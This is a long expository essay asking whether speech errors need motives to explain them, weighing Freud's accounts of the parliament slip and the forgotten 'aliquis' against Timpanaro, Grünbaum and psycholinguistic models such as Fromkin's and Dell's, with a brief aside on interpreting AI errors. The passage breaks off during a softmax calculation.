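# Do slips and errors need motives to explain them? The question in people and in AI systems

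## The question: a wrong word and two ways to explain it

A slip of the tongue occurs when a speaker says something other than what they meant to say. People make similar slips when they write, read and handle objects. Linguists, psychologists, psychoanalysts and philosophers have disagreed since the 1890s about what explains these errors. Some explanations hold that the error expresses something the person wanted or feared. Others attribute it to a fault in the processes that produce speech and action, which can happen without any motive. The dispute now extends to AI systems, which also make errors when they write, converse and carry out tasks, including some that look like signs of a wish.

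Both sides can use an example from the Austrian parliament. The president of the House of Deputies was supposed to open a sitting, but after announcing how many members were present, he declared it closed. Laughter in the chamber alerted him, and he corrected himself. Freud (1901), in *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, took the story from the philologist Rudolf Meringer, who had told it in a Vienna newspaper in 1900. In 1895, Meringer and the psychiatrist Carl Mayer had published a large collection of errors in speech and reading.

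Meringer thought it probable that the president wished he could already close a sitting from which he expected little good, and that this side thought had partly broken through. He added that, in his observation, people very often swap words of opposite meaning, because such words are closely associated in the speaker's mind and easy to call up by accident. It isn't clear whether he meant this second remark to supplement the first or to weaken it. Freud's German text attributes both remarks to Meringer, but A. A. Brill's 1914 English translation closes the quotation marks before them, so an English reader takes the wish to be Freud's idea.

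Freud accepted the wish as the explanation. He considered the president's slip an easy case because an inner objection to the spoken sentence is immediately plausible. He returned to it in a later lecture, *The Psychology of Errors* (republished by HackerNoon in 2023), where he argued that the error has a meaning of its own. In his view, the president expected nothing good of the assembly and would have been glad to end it immediately, and the slip expressed that wish. Freud also granted that opposites are closely associated, but he did not think this association was enough to explain the slip.

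In 1981, Sherry Turkle, who studies how people live with computers, assigned Freud's chapters on slips to her introductory class on psychoanalytic theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, Turkle (2004) recalls telling the class that the president's slip of saying "closed" for "open" showed mixed emotions, perhaps anxiety about what the members had on their agenda. An undergraduate who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory objected. She said that "closed" and "open" are far apart in a Freudian dictionary, and as far apart as C and O in Webster's. But in a computational dictionary, which she thought the human mind contained, the two words share one symbol and differ only by a sign of opposition, so "closed" is stored as minus "open". She concluded that the slip required no ambivalence, only something like a power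 surge that dropped a bit and lost the minus sign.

Some computers, for example, store a number as a size plus one bit for its sign, so a tiny fault in the machinery can turn 5 into −5, a large error in meaning. The student's version has a small defect. If "closed" is minus "open", losing the minus sign turns "closed" into "open", but the president said "closed" when he meant "open", so he would have had to gain a minus sign. The argument still works if the surge can flip the sign in either direction, or if "open" is the word that carries the minus sign. A more serious problem is that she assumed the dictionary and offered no evidence for it.

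Turkle heard in the reply a shift from explaining the slip by its meaning to explaining it by a mechanism. She wondered at the time whether a whole culture was moving the same way, towards a picture of the mind that had no use for ideas like ambivalence. By 2004 she thought the relationship between psychoanalysis and computing had turned out to be far more complicated than that. The student said only that the substitution does not *require* ambivalence. The president may still have dreaded the sitting, even if the slip can be explained without it.

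### Some terms

People use "slip", "mistake" and "error" more or less interchangeably in everyday English, and so do Freud's translators (Brill's chapter on slips of the tongue is titled "Mistakes in Speech"). The differences matter here because an explanation that suits one sort of error may not suit another.

A *slip* is an action or utterance that departs from what the agent intended at that moment, although the intention was sound. Freud's lecture mentions a cartoon professor who means to take his own hat but picks up the wrong one because he is thinking about his next book. A *lapse* is a failure of memory or attention, such as forgetting a familiar name or walking past the postbox with the letter still in one's pocket. A *mistake* is an action that goes as intended but rests on a false belief or a bad plan, as when someone walks to platform 4 because last year's timetable put the train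 there. If the president had believed that the day's business was over, he would have meant to say "closed", and his error would have been a mistake. He corrected himself when the members laughed, which is good evidence that it was a slip.

Cutler and Fay (1978), in their *Introduction* to a new edition of Meringer and Mayer's book, define speech errors more broadly. They compare spontaneous speech with a skilled actor reciting lines with perfect fluency, and count every departure from that standard as an error, including stutters, false starts and unintended pauses. Most of the argument about motives concerns a narrower class of errors, in which a recognisable wrong word or sound replaces the right one.

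A *motive* is a desire, fear or aim that inclines an agent towards an outcome, whether or not the agent is aware of it. A fear of the dentist can be a person's motive for putting off the phone call even if they sincerely believe they have been too busy. *Ambivalence* is having motives that pull in opposite directions on the same matter at the same time, such as wanting both to go to a party and to stay at home. The president may have been ambivalent in this sense, torn between duty and reluctance. Turkle's classroom version makes a stronger claim than Meringer's because it adds that the ambivalence was unconscious, and a man can be fully aware that he would like to go home.

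A *mechanism* here is the set of parts and operations that produces a result. If a letter keeps dropping out of someone's typing because the key sticks, the key is part of the mechanism, and nobody looks for a motive. A *motivational explanation* of an error cites a motive that the error expresses or serves. A *mechanistic explanation* cites the parts and operations that produced the error, such as noise, competition between candidate words, or habit.

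The last term, *intentional state*, comes from philosophy and means a state that is about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the desire for coffee is about coffee. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose", though intentions are intentional states, as are beliefs and desires. A low battery or a blocked pipe can affect what happens next, but it is not about anything. Every motive, as defined above, is an intentional state. The definition of a slip also includes one, because a slip departs from what the agent intended.

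### What there is to explain about one wrong word

Someone who asks why the president said "closed" may be asking why his sentence went wrong at all, why it went wrong in this way, or why it went wrong on this occasion. Much of the disagreement between people who explain slips by motive and people who explain them by mechanism comes from answering one of these questions and treating the others as settled.

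Freud saw part of this. In the lecture he complains that inquiries into slips had asked only when and under what conditions people make them. Fatigue, headache, excitement and distraction are all good answers to that question. But a speaker could say any number of wrong words, so Freud asked what, if anything, makes the speaker say one in particular. Until somebody explains that, he thought, the slip remains a psychological accident, even if its physiology is fully known.

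The power surge shows what he meant. A surge could explain why the president's sentence went wrong somewhere, but not why he said "closed". A disturbance with no further structure might as easily have produced a stammer, a cough, or a word from the next item of business. To get from the surge to "closed", the student needed the other half of her story, the dictionary in which opposites differ by one sign, and that half provides nearly all of the explanation. Even the dictionary doesn't explain why the surge changed that word and not "presence", which the president had just used and which also has an opposite. He could have announced the members' absence instead. The student could reasonably answer that the fault struck the later word by chance, but the surge alone would still not explain this particular error.

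Freud moved quickly, though, from the need for a further answer to the idea that it would be a purpose. His own lecture describes a slip that is evidence against this step. At a wedding between the Helmholtz and Siemens families, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond toasted the new firm of "Siemens and Halske" when he should have named Helmholtz. Siemens & Halske was a famous Berlin company, so "Halske" would come easily to anyone in the city who had just said "Siemens and". That explains precisely why he said "Halske", without assuming he had any wish about the bride or groom. Freud himself attributes the slip to easy association.

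Meringer's remark about opposites could also explain the president's slip. Cutler and Fay include the substitution of opposites, such as "never" for "always", among the errors that arise when a speaker retrieves a word from the mental store of vocabulary. They list it alongside substitutions within one field of meaning, such as "toes" for "fingers", where a wish is hard to find. If speakers regularly swap opposites regardless of what they want, then "closed" for "open" is among the likelier errors in that sentence, and the wish explains less than it seemed to. But a reluctance to sit through the day could still make a likely error likelier, and a general tendency to swap opposites doesn't rule that out.

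Both explanations have more trouble with the timing of the slip. Tiredness makes errors more frequent over an evening, but it doesn't explain why a particular sentence goes wrong. The wish doesn't explain the timing on its own either, since the president had presumably opened other unwelcome sittings without a slip. To explain fully why it happened that day, we would need to know what was different about the day, such as a bad night, an interruption or an unusually grim agenda. The anecdote doesn't include these details, and retold stories of single slips rarely do.

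### Four positions, and why AI raises the stakes

The broadest claim is that all or nearly all slips have a motive. Freud comes close to it when he reports that he could attribute hardly any slip in his own collection to the interplay of sounds alone, and that he almost always found some disturbing influence from outside the intended speech.

The opposing view is that no slip needs a motive to explain it. The psychologist Gary Dell, in a 1995 chapter that Language Log's *What would Freud say?* quotes at length, explains the characteristics of slips by the information processing needed to produce language. The Italian philologist Timpanaro, in *Freudian Slips and Slips of the Freudians*, holds that the factors Freud treated as merely favouring circumstances were, in the overwhelming majority of cases, the only causes.

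A more modest position is that slips can happen without a motive, but that a motive sometimes influences which wrong word comes out.

It is also possible that both explanations are fully true of the same event, because the wish and the operations of the speech system are two descriptions of it rather than competing causes.

The choice between these explanations affects what we may infer from an error. Meringer inferred the president's reluctance from the circumstances, since the sitting promised little good, and then used it to explain the wrong word. Freud likewise says that we are inclined to find the error meaningful because we know the situation in which it occurred. It is much riskier to start with the error and infer a wish that nobody had suspected.

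How risky depends on how often the same error would turn up without the wish. In the language of probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{motive}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{no motive}\mid\text{error})}=\frac{P(\text{motive})}{P(\text{no motive})}\times\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{motive})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{no motive})}$$

The left side gives the odds that the motive was present, given that the error has occurred. They equal the odds before the error multiplied by a ratio, the probability of the error with the motive divided by its probability without it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that presidents who dread a sitting say "closed" for "open" twice in a thousand openings, and that presidents who don't dread it do so once. The slip then doubles the odds of dread. If one president in five dreads a given sitting, the slip raises the probability of dread from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent.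 The slip is some evidence of dread, but a listener who concluded from it that the president dreaded the sitting would still be wrong about two times in three.

For an AI system, both terms on the right provide a weaker basis for inferring a desire. Nobody doubts that the president had wishes, and there was independent reason to think he had this one. People disagree about whether a language model has desires at all, so the odds beforehand are in dispute, and an observer who hopes to settle the matter by pointing to an error must rely entirely on the ratio. If errors of the same form also come from noise, habit or strong association, the ratio may not be far above one. An answer opposite to the one the instructions called for is then weak evidence that the model desired to give it. "Error" is a more neutral word than "slip" here, because it requires only a standard, such as the instruction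 or the facts, that the output fails to meet, while a slip, by the definition above, requires an intention.

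## Freud's case that slips have motives

Freud's theory of slips requires two intentions. The speaker intends to say one thing, but something else they want, fear or object to interferes, and the slip is a compromise between the two. The philosopher Frank Cioffi, writing in the London Review of Books, retells a joke that fits the theory well. A nervous vicar introduces a Mrs Schlitt as Mrs Pliss. He is trying to say her name but is afraid of the rude word it resembles. "Pliss" keeps some of the name's sounds but resembles a different rude word.

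Freud returned to the theory in his lectures at the University of Vienna, which Joan Riviere translated as *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis* (1922). In passages excerpted in Gillard's *Freud Resources*, Freud says that a slip of the tongue can occur only if the speaker has suppressed an intention to say something. He also allows for ambivalence, arguing that proof of one purpose does not rule out the opposite purpose in the same person.

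The suppression can be ordinary tact, as with the vicar. It can also be *repression*, Freud's term for keeping an unwelcome thought out of awareness. Many of Freud's explanations depend on repression, and those explanations are much harder to check.

Freud called tiredness, distraction and similarity of sound *Begünstigungen*, favouring circumstances, and compared them to the setting of a robbery. A man robbed of his watch and purse in a dark, lonely street would be foolish to tell the police that loneliness and darkness took them. Timpanaro points out that this comparison gives language very little role in slips. For Freud, the similarity between two words only gives the suppressed thought a way out and contributes nothing else to the slip.

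In this comparison, Freud assumes that a thief took the watch, but it could also have fallen out of a pocket in the dark. He has to show that slips are like thefts rather than accidental losses, and he relies on worked examples to do so.

### The word missing from Virgil

One of those examples fills a whole chapter of *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*. It concerns a forgotten word, which is strictly a lapse and not a slip, but Freud's German term *Fehlleistung* ("faulty function") covers both. Freud recounts how, on a holiday trip, he met a young man of academic education who knew some of his work. They were both Jewish, and they talked about the social position of Jews. The young man complained bitterly that his generation could not develop its talents. He wanted to finish with a line from Virgil's *Aeneid* in which Dido, whom Aeneas has abandoned, calls for a future avenger:

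*Exoriare aliquis nostris ex ossibus ultor*

The young man said *Exoriare ex nostris ossibus ultor*, leaving out *aliquis* ("someone") and reversing *nostris* and *ex*. Freud gave him the correct line, *Exoriare aliquis nostris ex ossibus ultor*, which means roughly "arise, someone, from our bones, as an avenger". The young man then remembered Freud's claim that people never forget without a reason, and challenged him to find the reason here.

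Freud asked the young man to focus on the missing word and report whatever came into his head, without judging it. This is *free association*, Freud's usual method for finding hidden thoughts. The young man divided the word into *a* and *liquis*, which led him to relics, liquidation and fluid. Relics reminded him of Simon of Trent, a child saint whose remains he had seen in a church two years earlier, and of the old accusation that Jews practised ritual murder. He then thought of an article about St Augustine's views on women, and of an old gentleman named Benedict whom he had met the previous week.

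Freud remarked that the young man was naming saints and Church Fathers, and added another, Origen. The young man next thought of St Januarius, whose blood is kept in a phial in a church in Naples. Believers hold that it liquefies every year on a certain holy day. When Freud asked for more about the miracle, the young man explained that people become very agitated when it is late. He said that once, during the French occupation, a general had pointed out his soldiers to the priest and said he hoped the miracle would happen very soon.

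The young man then hesitated. He had thought of something, but it was too intimate to tell, and he saw no connection with the missing word. Freud said he would find the connection himself. The young man admitted that he was thinking of a woman from whom he might receive news that would be unwelcome to both of them. Freud guessed that she had missed her period, and he was right. He said he had based the guess on the young man's mentions of the calendar saints, the blood that must flow on a particular day and the threat in case it did not. The young man asked whether Freud really believed that this worry had made him forget *aliquis*, and Freud said that it seemed to him "absolutely certain".

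In Freud's reconstruction, the young man was wishing for descendants who would avenge his people when he had the opposing thought that he would be in great difficulty if he heard that a descendant was already on the way. This objection to having children disturbed the quotation that expressed the wish for them. It became attached to *aliquis* through a chain from *liquis* to fluid to blood. Freud concedes that this connection is strained and looks like an artificial detour.

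He still needs the detour, though. The whole line is about descendants, so that subject doesn't explain why the young man forgot "someone" in particular. He remembered *exoriare*, "arise", which has at least as much to do with birth. His shortened version still calls on an avenger to arise from "our bones", so if an objection to descendants caused the omission, the omission did not remove the wish for them.

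By Freud's account, the young man's fear was real. He confessed to it and added that the woman was Italian and that he had visited Naples with her. All this gave him good reason to think of St Januarius. Whether the fear had made him forget a word some minutes earlier, before anybody had mentioned saints, is a separate question.

The conversation may also not have taken place. In a 2016 notice for a seminar on Timpanaro's dispute with the Freudians, the psychotherapist Anthony Stadlen reports that Peter Swales proposed that the young man never existed and the worry about a pregnancy was Freud's own. Stadlen thinks later research, including his own, has strengthened the proposal. Freud valued the example because it came from a stranger who was free of neurosis, so it would lose much of its value as evidence if Swales were right. The objections that follow apply even if Freud reported the conversation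 accurately.

### What copyists do to unusual lines

Timpanaro's alternative comes from his work as an editor of texts. People who copy or recite a passage tend to replace its unusual expressions with familiar ones, usually without noticing. He calls this *banalisation*. *The Freudian Slip* gives examples from Italian literature. Dante wrote the archaic *enno* for "are", but various manuscripts have the ordinary *sono*. People who recite a famous line by Ariosto often modernise *antiqui* to *antichi*, although the rhyme favours the older form. Timpanaro himself believed from boyhood that the poet Foscolo had pictured himself sitting on his brother's *tomba*, "tomb", but Foscolo had written *pietra*, "stone", which Italians do not normally use for a tomb.

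*Aliquis* is an easy word to lose in this way. The verb *exoriare* is in the second person singular, as if Dido were speaking to an avenger in front of her, but *aliquis* leaves his identity open. Timpanaro calls the combination highly anomalous and says that German can hardly reproduce it. Wilhelm von Hertzberg's German translation kept the vagueness but lost the direct address, while Johann Heinrich Voss's kept the direct address but dropped "someone". The young man, who probably knew the line only from school, made the same simplification in Latin that Voss had made in German. Freud treated his reversal of *nostris* and *ex* as an attempt to hide the gap, but it also fits Timpanaro's explanation, because the new order can be translated word for word into German.

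Timpanaro raises an objection to his own explanation. Educated Germans and Italians used to quote Latin and Greek perfectly, including constructions their own languages lack. An odd construction therefore makes an error more likely but not inevitable, and it doesn't explain why this man forgot the word on this occasion.

Six of Freud's defenders, including Juliet Mitchell and Jacqueline Rose, replied to Timpanaro in the *New Left Review* in 1975. By Timpanaro's account, nearly all of them told him that Freud had accepted linguistic factors but classed them only as favouring circumstances. He answered that he knew this and had devoted a chapter to disputing that classification. In his view, banalisation is a cause in its own right because it is an active process, in which people change strange expressions to fit their own habits of speech.

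Timpanaro better explains which word went missing. His explanation covers both departures from Virgil's text and assumes very little about the young man beyond his language and schooling. Neither he nor Freud explains the timing well. The psychoanalyst Charles Rycroft, in *Timpanaro and The Freudian Slip*, reports that Freud failed to ask whether the young man would have made the same mistake a month, a year or five years earlier. If he had always misquoted the line, this particular worry could not be the reason.

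Rycroft's own surname shows that the same error can have different causes. People often write it "Ryecroft", even when they know him quite well, and he puts this down to banalisation. But he is sure that one old man does it to remind him that his father knew George Gissing, who wrote a novel about a Henry Ryecroft. No one could tell from the spelling alone which explanation was right.

Timpanaro also argues that free association could have led the young man to the same worry from any word in the line. *Ossibus*, for instance, means "bones", and bones lead to relics more directly than *aliquis* does. Freud gives another example in a footnote. The young man told him afterwards that *exoriare* had kept forcing itself on his attention, and suggested that this was only because it was the first word of the line. Freud asked for his associations to it, and he said "exorcism", which Freud connected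 with the saints. So a word the young man had not forgotten led to the same group of thoughts. Freud concluded that *exoriare* was standing in for the missing word, but the association could equally be evidence that the young man's thoughts would have gone to the saints from any starting point.

If the young man was so preoccupied with the pregnancy that every train of thought led to it, his associations from *aliquis* are less informative, even if a defender can reply that this preoccupation is just what Freud claimed. The associations show what was on his mind while he was making them, and they would have led to the pregnancy whether or not it had affected his memory of Virgil.

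### Whether a shared theme shows a cause

Suppose that only *aliquis* had led to the worry. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum would still not accept that the worry caused the omission. In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis* (2012), Grünbaum argues that a similarity of theme between two mental events never shows by itself that one caused the other, however close the similarity is. To show that a factor *X* is causally relevant to an outcome *Y* within some class of cases *C*, we have to show that *X* makes a difference to how often *Y* occurs:

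$$P(Y\mid X\text{ and }C)\neq P(Y\mid \text{not-}X\text{ and }C)$$

Grünbaum explains the point with two dreams. A woman he calls Agnes visits Frank Lloyd Wright's house Fallingwater, which she had never seen or heard of before, and that night she dreams for the first time of a house just like it. It is reasonable to think the visit shaped the dream. Grünbaum might also dream of a house after seeing houses during the day. But he sees houses every day, including the days before he dreams of something else, so seeing them makes no difference to whether he dreams of a house, even though the dream shares their theme.

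If the young man was waiting for news from the woman, he had presumably been worried for days and had said thousands of words in that time without forgetting them. To test Freud's explanation, we would have to compare people who quote the line while fearing a pregnancy with people who quote it without that fear. If both groups drop *aliquis* equally often, the fear makes no difference. Nobody could realistically assemble these groups. In a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum replies that Freud also proposed a general hypothesis, that slips come from motives of "unpleasure", meaning a wish to avoid something painful. Statistics could test that hypothesis. He adds that many people remember painful experiences vividly and even obsessively, so we would need to know how often people forget such experiences and how often they remember them.

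Some philosophers, including Karl Jaspers and at one time Paul Ricoeur, held that Freud was interpreting meanings and was wrong to present his interpretations as causal explanations. On that view, Grünbaum's demand would be misplaced. Grünbaum rejects the view because Freud plainly claimed that motives cause slips. His more interesting opponents agree that Freud claimed this, but disagree with Grünbaum about what counts as evidence for a cause.

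### The argument from matching content

Everyday explanations of action seem to break Grünbaum's rule. We see a woman reach for a glass and conclude that she wanted a drink, without comparing groups of thirsty and unthirsty people. In *Patterns of Interpretation*, James Hopkins explains why this is reasonable. The same words, "she gets a drink", describe both what she wanted and what she brought about. We ordinarily find the causes of people's actions by looking for such matches, so finding a match in content can be a way of finding a cause. Hopkins says Freud's interpretation of dreams extends this practice. In an earlier defence, *Epistemology and Depth Psychology* (1988), he claims that psychoanalysis gives the best explanation of a range of facts and that its critics do not fully take this into account.

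Thomas Nagel defended a similar position against Grünbaum in The New York Review of Books, and credited it partly to Hopkins and Richard Wollheim. He argued that countless simple cases show that people's beliefs and desires cause what they do, and that we can identify these causes by making sense of the person as a whole. He concluded that we may apply the same method to a unique event, where statistics are impossible. In the *aliquis* case, he thought we have to judge whether the explanation is a believable extension of ordinary psychology and more plausible than its rivals. Grünbaum asked whose judgement would decide, given that schools of psychoanalysts disagree about what makes sense of the same behaviour.

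Wollheim (1995), in *Desire, Belief, and Professor Grünbaum's Freud*, objects that Grünbaum considers only the cause and the effect in a causal claim. He insists that the "causal microstructure", the steps by which a motive produces its effect, is fundamental to Freud's hypotheses. Grünbaum answered that he had described such steps himself, for Freud's theory of paranoia, and that nobody had produced evidence for them. Extra steps make an explanation more specific, but without separate evidence they also make it more likely to be wrong.

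Hopkins and Nagel are right about the woman and the glass, but her case has features that most of Freud's cases lack. Hopkins notes that a desire normally stops operating once the person believes it has been satisfied. If the woman wanted the drink, she should drink it and then turn to something else. If she pours it over a plant, we have to revise our explanation. The match between her desire and the result is also short enough to state in one sentence.

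The president's slip comes fairly close to this pattern, because he would like the sitting to be closed and declares it closed. The *aliquis* slip does not, because the young man wanted there to be no pregnancy and left a pronoun out while reciting Virgil. No single description fits both the wish and the omission, so Freud connects them through associations with fluid, saints and blood.

A weaker version of Freud's explanation would avoid this difficulty. Perhaps the worry merely distracted the young man, and he forgot the word he remembered least firmly. That is quite plausible, and Freud does say that the contrary thought came from a source that would divert attention. But then a worry about an unpaid debt would have had the same effect as one about a possible pregnancy. The content of the worry would not explain why he forgot that particular word, and nobody could use the missing word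 to discover the worry.

### How easily a match arises by chance

A match is good evidence when it would rarely occur by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any given worry has a 10 per cent chance of being connectable to a given error when the worry had nothing to do with it. An interpreter who names one worry in advance will then find a false match one time in ten. An interpreter who learns about the error first, and may choose among *m* worries, has a larger chance of finding at least one:

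$$1-(1-p)^m$$

Here *p* is the chance that any one worry matches the slip by coincidence, and the formula treats the worries as independent. With *p* at 0.1 and twenty worries, the chance that at least one matches is about 88 per cent. If a real motive would always produce a match, a match with a worry named in advance multiplies the odds that it was the cause by ten, while a match with a worry chosen afterwards multiplies the odds that some worry was the cause by only about 1.14. This is one reason experimenters who test Freud's claim fix the motive before the slip occurs.

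Long chains make matches even easier to find. If every idea leads to five others, eight steps offer 390,625 possible paths. Many will end in the same places, but together they will still cover much of what a person thinks about. The young man followed one of these paths to the woman himself; Freud did not search through them for a match. But Freud did help. He grouped the saints, asked for the story of the miracle, pressed on when the young man hesitated, and began his interpretation when they reached something that could serve as a motive. If the first uncomfortable thought had been about money, "liquidation" could already have connected it to the slip.

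Interpreters can also choose how to describe the facts. Cioffi, whose general complaint is that Freud "can connect anything with anything", discusses a woman whom Freud treated for a compulsion. She would run from her room into another room, stand beside a table with a stained cloth and ring for the maid. On her wedding night, her husband had failed to have intercourse and had run repeatedly from his room to hers. In the morning he poured red ink on the sheets so that the maid would not think less of him. Fritz Schmidl argued that the fit between the two scenes was enough to connect them without any general law. The match is much more detailed than the one in the *aliquis* case. Cioffi accepts that such coherence can be evidence, but he wonders whether the resemblance lies in the events or in Freud's wording of them, such as his use of "running" for both.

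### Thoughts that speakers admit and thoughts that they deny

The danger of choosing the motive afterwards is much smaller when the speaker already knows what he was trying not to say. Rycroft takes an example from the analyst Viktor Tausk, who was probably describing himself. A baptised Jew was with a lady who was expressing antisemitic opinions when he called his sons *Juden* ("Jews") instead of *Jungen* ("youngsters"). He explained afterwards that he had felt he ought to tell the truth and set his sons an example, but was afraid of the unpleasantness it would cause.

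Following Timpanaro, Rycroft calls this a gaffe and not a Freudian slip, because the man's wishes to be discreet and to be truthful were both fully conscious. It is still a slip in the ordinary sense, since he meant to say *Jungen*. It also meets the condition in Freud's lectures, because the man was suppressing something he had intended to say. So it supports the claim that a suppressed intention can disturb speech, but it is no evidence that *repressed* thoughts do so. The man might also have said *Juden* even if he had nothing to confess, because the two words sound alike and the lady had just been talking about Jews.

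The case of the young man who forgot *aliquis* is less straightforward than Freud's talk of repression suggests. He knew he was worried about the woman, which is why he was reluctant to mention her. He was not aware of any link between this worry and the line of Virgil, and had only Freud's word that there was one. Hopkins emphasises that people can usually tell us what they want or fear without inferring it from their behaviour. It doesn't follow that they can tell which want or fear made them forget a word.

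When the speaker sincerely denies the thought, we lose even this limited help. The denial may be mistaken, since people do not know everything about themselves, but Freud could attribute it to *resistance*, an unconscious effort to keep the thought hidden. Cioffi compares this reasoning to a character's reply in Evelyn Waugh's *Brideshead Revisited*. A priest asks the character what it would mean if the Pope predicted rain and none fell, and he supposes that it must have been raining spiritually, but people were too sinful to see it. If agreement is taken to confirm the motive and denial to reveal resistance, the speaker's answer cannot count against the interpretation, and so it cannot support it either.

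## How speech and action go wrong without a motive

Anyone who thinks slips lack motives has to do more than find faults in Freud's reasoning. They have to explain how ordinary speaking and acting could produce slips, including the ones that sound revealing. Linguists and psychologists have mostly tried to do this by collecting large numbers of slips, because a pattern that holds across hundreds of errors doesn't depend on one interpreter's account of one conversation.

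*The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (Fromkin, 1971) gives an estimate of about 8,800 errors for Meringer's two collections, published in 1895 and 1908. For each error, Meringer recorded the speaker's date of birth and education, the time of day, and how tired or unwell the speaker was. Asking for these details reportedly made him the most unpopular man at the University of Vienna. The psychologist Donald MacKay reported in 1970 that none of them correlated with the nature of the error. Tiredness may still make slips more frequent, but it apparently doesn't determine the kind of slip. Fromkin, a linguist, left out Meringer's questions to protect her own reputation. She used more than 600 errors that she, her colleagues and her friends had noted over three years.

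### What stays in place when speech goes wrong

Most of these errors involve single sounds. One speaker who meant "keep a tape" said "teep a cape", and another turned "the zipper is narrow" into "the nipper is zarrow". Swapped sounds nearly always come from the same position in their syllables, so first consonants swap with first consonants, vowels with vowels, and last consonants with last consonants. Fromkin found only two exceptions among her own examples, "whipser" for "whisper" and "aks" for "ask".

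Even slips that produce nonsense words follow the rules of the speaker's language. Somebody who meant "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument". The speaker had planned to say "a", but "an" is correct before "arrent". Nobody plans to say "arrent", so the sounds must have changed places before the speaker chose between "a" and "an". A later stage of speech production then applied the usual rule to the wrong word.

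Similarly, when speakers swap or replace whole words, nouns usually replace nouns and verbs replace verbs, as the psycholinguist Merrill Garrett argued in 1975. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a speaker who meant "they must be too tight for you" said "you must be too tight for them". The pronouns changed places, and "they" became "them" to fit its new position.

Butterworth (1981), in *Speech errors*, quotes one of Freud's own examples of this kind of slip alongside Meringer and Mayer's "Die Milo von Venus", for the Venus de Milo. A German speaker meant to complain that someone was powdering *dich* ("yourself") with *meiner* ("my") puff, but said *mich* ("me") with *deiner* ("your") puff. The speaker swapped the two people, but each German word still took the ending that its position required. A wish might explain the swap, but it doesn't explain the endings,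 which follow the same rule in slips about unrelated subjects such as statues and tight shoes.

Speakers also replace words with their opposites. Fromkin lists "hot" for "cold", "bottom" for "top", and "oral" for "written". Another of her speakers said "I really like to" before changing it to "hate to get up in the morning". She suggests that people store a word's meaning as a set of features, each with a plus or minus value. "Like" and "hate" are both verbs about desire, but one has a plus where the other has a minus. A speaker who gets only that value wrong when searching for a word will say the opposite word.

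Turkle's student gave almost the same explanation ten years later, but this one avoids the defect in hers, because each word carries its own sign and the error can go in either direction. Some evidence also suggests that speakers can get a single feature wrong. When a speaker says "glear plue sky" for "clear blue sky", the vocal cords vibrate on the first consonant of "clear" instead of the first consonant of "blue", and everything else about the two consonants is correct. But that evidence comes from sounds. Fromkin calls her model of how people store words highly speculative, and nobody has observed a plus or minus sign attached to "like".

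A collection also depends on what its collector hears. A listener may miss a misplaced consonant but will probably notice when someone says "hot" for "cold", so opposites may make up a larger share of the slips in a notebook than of those in real speech. Fromkin worried about her own "desire" to hear certain errors, but was reassured that Donald Boomer and John Laver had found similar kinds of error in more than a hundred slips from tape recordings. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues also worked from transcribed recordings in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*. Newer collections use audio too, and their compilers classify errors more strictly. These changes have made the data more reliable but have not revived the idea that slips are mostly disguised wishes.

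### Words and sounds in competition

Gary Dell's 1986 model explains why these regularities occur together. It links related stored items, including words, parts of words and individual sounds. Activity in one item passes to the items linked to it, which then compete to be selected. This process is called *spreading activation*. Separate rules build a frame for what the speaker is about to say, a row of empty slots that each accept only one kind of item, such as a noun or a first consonant.

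Suppose a speaker wants to say "barn door". The intended meaning activates both words. In each small step of time, every active item passes a fraction of its activity along its links, while its own activity fades. In simplified form, the activity *A* of an item *j* changes like this:

$$A_j(t+1)=(1-q)\,A_j(t)+p\sum_i A_i(t)$$

Here *q* is the rate at which activity fades, *p* is the fraction that passes along each link, and the sum covers all the items linked to *j*. The links work in both directions, so "barn" activates the sounds *b*, *ar* and *n*, and those sounds pass some activity back to every word that contains them.

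The most active item of the right kind fills each slot. If the speaker means to say "barn door", the first consonant should be *b*, because "barn" is the current word and has received an extra boost. But the speaker is already preparing "door", so *d* is active too. If activity left over from earlier speech puts *d* ahead, the speaker says "darn". Once an item has been used, its activity drops to zero, which normally prevents the speaker from repeating it. Since *b* is unused and still active, it fills the first slot of the next word, and the speaker says "darn bore". Volunteers make this error in experiments designed to provoke it.

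The slots account for most of the regularities. The *n* of "barn" cannot move to the beginning of "door", because that slot accepts only first consonants. A verb cannot fill a noun's slot, even if it is strongly activated. Opposites are strong competitors because they share most of their meaning and usually belong to the same part of speech. Preparing to say "open" therefore also activates "closed".

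The model also predicts that sound errors should form real words more often than chance. If *d* starts to compete with *b* at the beginning of "barn", the sounds *d*, *ar* and *n* together activate the word "darn". That word then passes activity back to *d* and strengthens it. A competing *g* would not be strengthened this way, because English has no word "garn".

People who speak faster should make more errors, and a larger share of those errors should be nonsense rather than real words. A hurried speaker has to fill each slot sooner, when the correct item has had less time to pull ahead, so errors become more likely. This feedback also needs several steps to build up, so in fast speech it has less time to turn errors into real words.

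A surplus of real words can have other causes. In Willem Levelt's theory, speakers monitor what they are about to say and can stop some errors before saying them. This monitoring might catch "garn" more easily than "darn". In *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023) contrast it with the feedback in the model that Dell developed with Peter Reich. Either process could make real words more likely without the speaker wishing for anything. This matters for Freud's argument because people look for hidden meanings in slips that form real words, rather than in slips like "garn door". If speech production favours real words, many slips will look meaningful regardless of what the speaker wants.

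### "Open" and "closed" with numbers

A toy calculation shows how competition could produce the president's slip. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation is not Dell's. Suppose that as the president reaches the crucial word, "open" has an activation of 1.0 and "closed" has 0.6, because the two words share so much of their meaning. A common formula called *softmax* turns these activations into probabilities. It gives the more active word the better chance but never rules the other one out. A setting called the *temperature* determines how much chance affects the choice. With a temperature of 0.1:

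$$P(\text{closed})=\frac{e^{0.6/0.1}}{e^{1.0/0.1}+e^{0.6/0.1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{4}}\approx 0.018$$

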